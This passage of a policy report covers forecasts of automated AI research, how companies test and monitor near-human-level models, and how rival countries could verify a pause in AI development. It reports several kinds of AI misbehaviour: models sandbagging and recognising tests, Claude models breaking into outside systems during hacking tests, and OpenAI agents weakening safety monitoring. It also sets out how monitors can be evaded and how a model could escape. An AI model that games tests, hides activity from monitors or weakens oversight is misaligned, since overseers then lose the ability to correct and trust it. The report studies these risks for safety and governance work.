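Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads and gets near-full automation by the end of 2027. In METR's simple forecasting model, which Fist and Khan cite, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

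Others expect a slower transition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would happen before 2029 and produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The bottleneck calculation gives one reason to take the slower forecasts seriously. If a tenth of research must still be done at human speed, research as a whole can never become more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Todd's curve assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at choosing what to try and knowing when to give up. On the other hand, relying on such bottlenecks a year ago would have produced a forecast that was too low.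 Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### An experiment that could settle the question

METR's trial broke down because developers would not work without AI, but a company could run a similar experiment without taking AI away. It could randomly assign half of its research teams to start using a new model immediately, while the others kept the previous model for 90 days. Anthropic already makes its capabilities researchers wait 14 days, so it would only have to extend that wait for some of them. Every team would have the same number of chips and choose its own projects, and the two groups would not share methods until the end.

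Outside assessors who don't know which model each team used would then measure how much the team's methods reduced the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. They would have to check the methods at large scale and include skills that are hard to score automatically. If teams with the old model cut the compute by 10% and teams with the new one cut it by 19%, the new model would have doubled the speed of the research, because two successive cuts of 10% add up to 19%. Extra chips or staff could not explain the difference.

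Several companies would need to repeat the experiment with each new model and publish the results. If teams with the new model did no better than the others, AI would be writing a lot of code without making research faster. If they did better, and their savings grew with each generation on the same number of chips, AI research would be speeding itself up.

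## Can testing show that a near-human-level system is safe to use?

The more a new model would speed up research, the more a company loses by holding it back for tests. The tests also matter more, because a model that runs experiments and writes training data can affect every later model. Before giving a model that work, a company needs to know what the model can do and whether it would misuse its position.

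### What to check before a model does research

Capability tests come first, because a company cannot choose safeguards without knowing what the model can do. A test may understate a model's ability because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To measure its full ability, testers give the model at least the tools, computing power and number of attempts it will have in use. They may also train it briefly on the test tasks, since a large jump in its score suggests that it already had the ability.

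Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of the model's research ability. METR relied mostly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days, about as long as Anthropic's voluntary waiting period, to run a few tests of its own, including one of open-ended research.

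Task-based tests of research ability stop being useful when models get nearly everything right, because the scores no longer distinguish a good researcher from a much better one. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best tests of this kind. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

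An alignment assessment then examines how the model uses its abilities. Testers put it in situations where it could get ahead by lying, breaking a rule or sabotaging someone's work. They read its written reasoning and sometimes look for reasoning it left out, using interpretability tools, which measure activity inside the neural network.

Good results in these situations may only mean that training taught the model to pass this kind of test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives this as one reason why outsiders find companies' alignment scores hard to interpret. Amodei therefore wants evaluators to examine training processes as well as finished models. Suppose a company finds that its model lies about failed experiments, trains it until the lying stops, and then repeats the same test. An auditor who had seen the training records would ask for a different test. The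 auditor could also check which rewards the model received and whether an earlier model could have tampered with its training data.

The company then combines the evidence in a safety case for one stated use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends doing most of this work before any internal use. It also proposes limits on which employees may use the model, a team to apply them and a board to oversee the team. The proposals draw on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which restrict laboratory use of a substance as well as its sale.

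The checks have to continue once the model is in use, because staff will give it longer tasks and new tools, and safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its misuse classifiers that it had overlooked for 11 months, according to ai.rud.is. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to have plans ready for likely emergencies, such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or a model caught seeking unmonitored access to a data centre.

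### Four minimum safeguards

In 2025, Clymer and colleagues proposed four minimum safeguards a developer should have in place before AI takes over most of the developer's research. They tied two to the automation of research and two to a later stage, when AI could rapidly make itself or other systems catastrophically dangerous.

| Needed by the time that | What the developer should do | What could otherwise happen |
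|---|---|---|
| AI agents do most of the research and engineering | Thoroughly understand how it trains its models, tests them and makes sure they are safe | A model sabotages safety work, and nobody understands the process well enough to notice |
| AI agents do most of the research and engineering | Detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Agents start unauthorised training runs or study how to evade oversight |
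| AI agents can dramatically speed up the development of catastrophic abilities | Quickly tell its home government about new catastrophic risks, including those from internal models | The government learns of the danger too late to prepare |
| AI agents can dramatically speed up the development of catastrophic abilities | Protect its software from well-funded attackers, insiders and the AI itself | A stolen or escaped model keeps improving elsewhere |

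They define agents as doing most of the work once a company would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers, which is true if agents more than double what each person gets done. Kwa's estimates of this increase at Anthropic, based on data from the spring, ranged from about 2 to 2.8 times, so the company has probably reached this point and should already have the first two safeguards.

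The later stage is much further off. AI agents would have to be able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions within about a year, with help from at most a handful of people. They would also have to do it with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. Clymer and colleagues accept that this may never happen. But they estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started when they published would still be preparing now.

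The safeguard in the first row is the hardest to reconcile with automation. Companies automate research so that their staff do not have to follow every step, and Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny fraction of the records its monitors flag. AI could explain the rest, but Clymer and colleagues argue that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.

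### A safety case for running training experiments

The safety case for a weak model can be short, because the model could not cause a disaster even if it tried. A company cannot make this argument about a system that does research almost as well as its staff, so the safety case has to rest on the model's goals, the safeguards around the model, or both.

Suppose a company wants to let a new model run training experiments for 30 days. The model would have 500 chips in an isolated computing cluster, with no access to the internet or to the weights of the company's main models. Its results would help staff decide how to train the next model. The safety case might have four premises:

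1. The model cannot get out of the cluster or obtain more chips.
2. The model will not try to distort the experiments.
3. If the model did distort an experiment, staff would find out before they relied on the result.
4. The other premises will remain true for all 30 days.

The company can test the first premise by having security experts and the model try to break out. The Hugging Face break-in shows that such tests can miss serious holes, but engineers know how to look for and repair them. The company can support the last premise by freezing the model and its permissions, and ending the trial if either changes.

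The weakest premise is that the model will not try to distort the experiments. The main evidence for it is good behaviour in tests, but a model that intended to distort important results later would also have a reason to behave well in them.

The company could try to make up for this by checking the experiments more thoroughly. Suppose the model runs 600 of them and staff repeat 30, chosen at random. If the model distorted 30 experiments, staff would have about a 79% chance of repeating at least one of those. If it distorted only one, the chance would be 5%. Staff should therefore repeat every experiment that will decide something important, which takes time and chips. Repeating an honestly run experiment would not reveal a bad design, such as one that left out the best alternative, so an expert would also have to read the design.

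A narrower use is easier to defend. If the model only made training code run faster, staff could run the old and new code and compare the results, so they would hardly need the premise about the model's goals.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a real argument of this kind. Published in August, it covers Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic calls only Model 2, and it bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Another is that if such misalignment existed, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models not being misaligned in this way, a premise that resembles the weakest one in the example.

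Anthropic considers such misalignment very unlikely because of its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Each reason alone supports at most "unlikely". Together they can make a stronger case, but only if a single flaw would not undermine all four.

For example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that training has given a model bad goals, and that a model with bad goals is a third as likely to pass each of three checks as a good one. If the checks are independent, passing all three cuts the chance of bad goals to just under 1%. But if a model that can fool one check can fool them all, passing three is no better evidence than passing one, and the chance is still about 8%. Anthropic lists undetected test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being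 tested, among the limits of its argument. If its models recognise tests more often than it thinks, both the alignment assessment and the good record of earlier models would be weaker evidence.

An outside reviewer can go through such an argument premise by premise. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and drew up a checklist for confirming the assumptions. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR found that Anthropic's argument about automated research did not adequately support the conclusion. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

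### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers who see only what a company chooses to show them may not know what to ask for. Embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access, are meant to solve this problem. Amodei wants them to examine models, check that the company keeps its promises, and report incidents.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this kind of access. Six people got company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that they can publish their conclusions about safety without a company veto. Anthropic can still make them remove some sensitive information.

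These terms are better than those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For that review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to work only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed what they wrote. It did not use the veto or remove anything. But readers may still be unable to check a conclusion that reviewers are free to publish. For example, Anthropic cut material from the study of its research speed, and METR could describe only in general terms what was missing.

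Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could form their own views. Readers could also tell a demanding evaluator from one that was too friendly with the company. Anthropic replies that some of the information would help malicious users or reveal trade secrets. This is a good reason to withhold some of it, but a company that decides for itself what is sensitive could also withhold what is merely embarrassing. A second evaluator or a government agency could settle disputed cases.

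Under Anthropic's rules for independence, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for this work and raised commitments of about $71 million from February to August 2026, so it should be able to operate without Anthropic's goodwill. Friendships are harder to rule out. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

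Using evaluators from different backgrounds is a more practical remedy than excluding everyone with friends in the industry, which would rule out many of the people who understand frontier models best. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. A second evaluator can rerun a repeatable test to check whether the first evaluator was too lenient.

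Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. Amodei's description of the evaluators' duties includes no power to stop a training run or a release. As Gyges points out, Anthropic can also revoke whatever authority it has given METR. The evaluators can only publish and persuade unless a law like the one Amodei proposes gives them the backing of a government agency.

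Six people are also very few for a company with about 30,000 research agents. If each of them read 50 flagged records a day and did nothing else, together they would read 1,500 in a working week, or 1.5% of the about 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag each week. More evaluators would help, but every outsider with deep access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

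Outside scrutiny has still been useful, sometimes by accident. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work on hacking tests and found three break-ins into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records. Staff came across these records in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

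### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test could mislead its testers by behaving differently from usual. To measure how often this happens, Anthropic has an investigator use interpretability tools to examine each record of an automated alignment test. A judge then scores the record from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that internal evidence links the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do.

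Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of these records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of these figures, criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

How much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results depends on which tests make it suspicious. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 tests, and behaves perfectly in the 43 where it suspects a test. If those 43 are an ordinary mixture of tests, the true rate of misbehaviour is 2 in 57, or 3.5%, which is not alarmingly higher than 2%. But if the model mostly becomes suspicious when it has a tempting opportunity to do harm, those are the tests that matter most, and the results are almost no evidence of what it would do with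 a real opportunity.

Believing that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things to a simulated company that it would not do to a real one. In the four break-ins that Anthropic examined, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the systems were connected to the internet by mistake.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a July incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was real, the model attacked just as often, so a belief that nobody would be hurt does not seem to explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement might come from better alignment, better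 recognition of tests, or both.

Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for example by basing them on records of ordinary work. They could also use interpretability tools to suppress the model's internal signs that it suspects a test, and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic's guidance tells Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training a model to do this worked, its awareness of a test would not make test results misleading, but a company would need evidence from real use to know that the training had worked.

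### Watching the model at work

Monitoring during use partly addresses test awareness, because it records what the model does in real work. It also covers far more behaviour than any set of tests could. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

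Finding the known cases again is encouraging, but it is an easy test because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. A model that hid its activity better might leave none of the signs the software looked for. Claude also reviewed the work of other Claude models, and if it shared a fault with them, it might not recognize the resulting behavior as a fault.

A company can test its monitoring by paying people to try to defeat it. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also found several. Both companies could then fix these vulnerabilities, but if one or two people could find them in three weeks, thousands of capable agents with months to look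 might find others.

OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases. In the same month, Anthropic showed in a stress test that harmful training data can pass a safety screen. A company therefore needs monitors that its agents cannot change, and it should not treat passing a screen as proof that data are harmless.

### AI as a judge of safety research

Companies will want AI to do much of the judging because they will have millions of records to review and more research than people can read. Searching records for break-ins is a fairly clear task, but deciding whether a proposed safety method would work is harder because nobody can look up the answer.

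In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had AI models choose between safety research proposals in 92 pairs and compared their choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that humans would agree about 77% of the time. Random guessing would match the experts half the time, and with only 92 pairs, luck could move the result by up to ten percentage points in either direction, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

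This is a small test of one kind of judgement, and the human figure suggests that experts disagree about many of the pairs. But the newer models are much better than their predecessors at programming and mathematics, so skill at those tasks does not seem to bring good judgement about safety research. A model that judges no better than chance could approve a safety method that does not work, even without intending sabotage.

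Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August risk report. Claude might notice a contradiction or a missing case that people overlooked, and staff can check these points. Its approval is much less useful, because Claude may have the same blind spots as the model under review, and on this evidence AI is a poor judge of safety research.

### Whether tests can ever show safety

Many critics say that tests can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. One serious failure proves that a model sometimes misbehaves, but a model that has behaved well a thousand times could still misbehave the next time.

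Even perfect test results can only put an upper limit on a model's likely failure rate. If a model behaves well in every one of n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about 3 times in n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,333. If 30,000 agents each completed ten tasks a day, that rate would mean up to 90 failures a day. To be confident of fewer than one a day, testers would need 900,000 tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model behaves the same way in both.

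Engineers in other fields do not rely on tests alone. Aircraft engineers also need to understand why parts fail, and they design the aircraft so that one failure does not bring it down. An AI company can likewise limit what a model can do and test the safeguards separately from the model. For example, it might train several models to misbehave in different ways and ask auditors who do not know the faults to find them. If the auditors find nine out of ten, the company has a measure of how well its audits work.

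But people can only plant faults they have thought of, and a fault that arises on its own may be harder to find. The theory is also far less developed than in aviation. Cotra writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. On this view, evaluators should spend less time verifying companies' claims and more time producing their own evidence.

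So the reply works best when people can check what the model produces and undo its mistakes. A company could make a reasonable case today for letting a near-human-level model speed up training code in an isolated cluster, but not for letting it design and train its successor with little supervision. A single undetected failure there might be permanent, and as the AI Futures Project points out, assessing a risk afterwards is useless if the first failure cannot be undone.

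A company could move from one use to the other in small steps and collect evidence at each step. It would still need new evidence whenever a step gave the model its first real chance to do lasting harm, because a model waiting for such a chance would have behaved well until then.

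## Can rivals verify that each has slowed down?

Safety tests at American companies would not show the United States what China was training, or show China what else those companies were doing. To check on each other, the two countries would need inspectors to confirm that owners were using known data centres only as declared. The inspectors would also need to look for undeclared data centres, because even a perfect record of activity at the known ones would not reveal them.

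Most proposals begin with compute because, unlike ideas, it is physical. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising places to check, since nobody can build a frontier model without it. Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, as *Introducing Plan A* points out, so two governments could in principle track every new chip from the factory.

### Finding and counting the chips

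Each country would declare how many AI chips it had and where they were. Inspectors from the other country would count them and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that countries could start doing this immediately. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but they are further from being ready. Such a chip would show roughly where it was by how quickly it responded to servers around the world, but an owner who extracted its secret key could fake the responses.

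Counting can show that chips are missing. If manufacturers have shipped a million chips to a country and inspectors find 970,000, the other 30,000 may be broken, smuggled abroad or hidden. The count cannot show what happened to them or how owners use the chips that inspectors found.

Chip smuggling makes verification harder. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's government might not know where all the smuggled chips in the country are. Even if it sincerely wanted a deal, it might then be unable to prove that it wasn't hiding them. He favors either enforcing the export controls on chips properly or repealing them.

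### Checking what the declared chips do

A visitor to a data centre can't tell whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Countries could therefore confine all training to a few audited clusters, where inspectors read the code and the owner records what every chip does. The inspectors would then check that the remaining chip time was too short for a forbidden training run.

The records would have to be very complete. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner can account for 99% of them, 72,000 are unexplained. At 10^15 useful operations a second, the unexplained chip-hours would add up to about 10^24 operations in four months, the threshold at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban a training run. Inspectors could confirm the records by re-running some of the declared work, but they would need a computer that both countries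 trusted not to leak secrets, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The chips outside these clusters would need equipment that permits only inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas a model that answers questions mostly sends and receives text. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between chips especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips might keep fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else.

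One full update to a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte. A link that carries 10 megabytes a second would need 28 hours to send it, but could still carry more than a million words of text every second. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody had put the fast cables back, which they could do without seeing any code.

This would miss training methods that exchange updates rarely and in compressed form, which developers are already working on. Regularly erasing the chips' memory would destroy any progress made between updates, but in an early test a provable erasure took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Developers prevented from training could also still use the same chips to run thousands of AI researchers looking for better algorithms. To stop that, inspectors would have to monitor what the models were writing, which is much more intrusive.

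A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, could show more of what a cluster is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes tapping every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to produce the original data inside a secure facility. The facility would check whether the data matched the hashes and complied with the rules.

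If auditors checked one job in 1,000, an owner who disguised a training run as 5,000 ordinary jobs would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding every check. But the auditors would have to be able to recognise a piece of training. A cheater might also hide information in the timing of messages, so the proposal adds a gateway that removes such signals. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open engineering questions, such as whether splitting the light in a fibre-optic cable leaves a strong enough signal, and whether factories could make enough taps in time.

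Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal less, because they let an owner prove mathematically that a computation followed an agreed rule without showing anyone the model or the customer's data. In small experiments, proving one output took more than a million times as long as producing it. If auditors demanded a proof for only one output in a billion, the proofs would add about 0.1% to the computing work, though proofs about long texts would take more computation.

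Special hardware could also provide proof. Some Nvidia chips can already be set to run only code that both sides have approved, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a government. A stronger design would put a secure processor beside each chip, in a case that destroyed the chip if someone tampered with it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI, focuses instead on equipment that countries could quickly add to their existing data centres.

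None of these methods can detect work in a data centre that inspectors do not know about.

### Checking people and research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Limits on chips alone would miss a lot of this research. One study cited in the paper found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep twice that much computing power unmonitored.

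A secret team would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at large scale. Scher proposes that inspectors review training on monitored clusters for methods nobody has seen before. A team that discovered a method on eight hidden chips would reveal it by using it on 50,000 declared ones. These reviews would not catch a team that also had a large hidden data centre.

Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a secret AI project. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets inspectors interview staff, and it lets member countries demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, though none has done so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that an AI scheme could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These methods can expose a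 project that cameras would miss, but they can fail against a small team whose members are loyal or afraid.

Known AI companies would face closer supervision. Inspectors might work there full time, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. AI could screen the companies' code for forbidden research, and employees from several departments could sign statements that none was taking place. Inspectors could also test the companies' models for unexplained gains.

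Automation makes secret research harder to find. A project that needs 500 scientists has 500 people who might reveal it, but one that needs only chips, a capable model and a dozen technicians has far fewer. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest challenge, especially if AI can do most of the research before an agreement starts. At declared sites, automation could help inspectors, because people object less to constant monitoring of an AI than of a person.

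### Undeclared compute and better software

Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in big companies' large data centres, which would be hard to hide. But a government could divert chips before an agreement began. According to figures quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could set aside 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute with a year's preparation, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of the diversion. The median estimate was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

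At about a kilowatt each, 1.5 million H100s would use 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce, although newer chips would do the same work with less power. Kokotajlo's team has worked through a scenario in which the Chinese government builds a secret data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station.

Software progress weakens a fixed compute limit and also makes hidden chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, 10,000 hidden chips can do after three years what would have taken 270,000 at the start. Inspectors who could at first rule out hidden clusters larger than 10,000 chips would by then have to rule out any larger than about 370 to give the same assurance. A research ban would slow software progress but not stop it, and Scher guesses that 1% to 10% of the present research effort would continue.

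Kokotajlo answers that software which helps a hidden project would help the open ones even more. If 1% of the world's chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, the companies with nearly all the others could do it in months. They could overtake a cheater, but only if they found out in time. They would also have to build superintelligence in a hurry, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

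### How ready the methods are

| Method | How intrusive it is | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring and counting chips | Low: reveals how many chips there are and where | Possible now; chips that report their location need better security |
| Inspecting data centres | Moderate: brings foreign inspectors into sensitive buildings | Possible now |
| Confining training to audited clusters | High: inspectors see code, data and records | Possible now with extensive access, but the countries have no computer they both trust |
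| Inference-only equipment | Low for secrets, but restricts what owners can do | Needs small changes to existing technology, then testing |
| Network monitoring | Moderate: auditors check samples of private traffic | Engineers are building a pilot |
| Cryptographic or hardware proofs | Low, if they work | Mostly research; existing chips may not resist a government |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | High for the people involved | In use for other purposes |

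Researchers disagree about how much the missing technology matters. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. They still thought countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement at short notice, because inspectors with enough physical access can do much of what the technology would do. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also considers some approaches workable and expects early research to reduce their cost and the security concerns they raise. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification would then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

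The AI Futures Project is more cautious about an agreement made without preparation. Each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips temporarily because it could not otherwise prove what the chips were doing. If inference-only equipment were ready in advance, countries could keep serving customers.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) is more optimistic. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running samples of the work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo stands to gain if this technology succeeds, and one rack is very different from a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. The evidence suggests that two willing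 governments could begin counting chips and inspecting buildings within months. They would probably need either years of preparation or a costly shutdown to be confident about what the other side was running.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Suppose a forbidden project would take 24 months with the compute available when a pause begins. If research speeds up in proportion to compute, the same project would take 12 months after compute doubles once and 6 months after it doubles twice. Inspectors who still need nine months to discover the project and organise a response would be in time after one doubling but three months late after two.

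Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies this problem with a model of two countries. It assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so the 24 months would fall to 17 and then 12. The leading country pauses at the Automated Coder stage, while a follower six months behind secretly carries on. The follower's progress each month is:

own research + 0.106 × remaining gap

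The last term represents copying from the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. Copying provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but contributes less as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

Compute keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example. This speeds up the follower's own research but not its copying. A secret effort that starts one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months, even though neither country advances before the effort begins.

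Gan then asks when both countries would choose to keep the agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, but if the rival does, both go back to racing and the cheater gets 1.0. If the chance of a response in time is p, the average payoff from cheating is:

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

This equals 2.5, the payoff from keeping the agreement, when p is about 32%. Deterrence therefore doesn't require near-certain detection, but at 32% a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

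Reaching 32% takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, that buys enough monitoring only if there are at least 6.9 months to catch the cheater. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer pay for the monitoring they need.

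| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader takes two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

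The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. The model also treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a three-year pause still reaches top-expert AI first, so this kind of cheating would not be decisive if only the final winner matters.

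The main example may also be too optimistic, because it assumes lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario Gan started from, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. At that level of risk, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not deter anyone. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat believable, but cooperation is then worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

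### Whether a five-year pause could last

Plan A would hold AI at the level of top human experts for 60 months. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile less than a third of the way through that period, and before the halfway point even with matched safety research. Agreeing to a longer pause does not make cooperation last longer. When Gan doubled the planned pause from three years to six in a version with slower AI progress, the last month in which cooperation was worthwhile stayed at 19.1.

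But compute would grow more slowly under Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes growth rates for 2034 to 2040 that average about 1.6-fold a year, so compute would double roughly every 18 months instead of every six. Growth that takes 18.9 months in Gan's example would then take about 57 months. By this rough scaling, the agreement could last almost the full five years.

Two other features of Plan A would shorten that time. It calls for publishing AI research and letting other countries catch up, so the rivals would be closer together when the pause began. In Gan's model, if the countries are equal and a six-month lead is decisive, cooperation isn't worthwhile even on the first day. The pause would also come at a much higher level of capability, where AI would do research about ten times as fast with the same compute. A secret project might then need far less time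 to get dangerously far ahead.

Gan's model does not specify how the inspectors work, and it assumes that a cheater's research compute keeps growing. If inference-only equipment limited a cheater to a fixed stock of hidden chips, the time others have to respond would shrink only as software improved. This is a strong reason to develop such equipment before a pause begins.

### Limiting chips or threatening to destroy them

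Besides cheaper monitoring and matched safety research, Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or planning an earlier restart. Limiting compute growth would address the cause more directly.

Forethought calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 under Plan A, and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's compute would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

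Forethought therefore leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. However, hidden projects could copy that software, and large models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones without it. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but governments could later lift a ban on new chips, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

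Plan A accepts the growth and relies on mutually assured compute destruction. For this threat to work in 2040, a country would have to detect a violation and destroy its rival's new data centres within hours. A violator might sabotage the monitoring equipment first, copy its models elsewhere and send troops to defend its data centres. A third power would complicate this further. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centres and China only the others, neither could stop Europe alone.

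Forethought worries most that governments would not carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops countries from attacking. Here the same fear would stop a country from punishing a cheater, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Both countries would also lose the factories and robots that could rebuild their chips, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. China would have another reason to hold back, because both countries would then have to rely on stored chips, and its compute would drop from about half of America's to a tenth.

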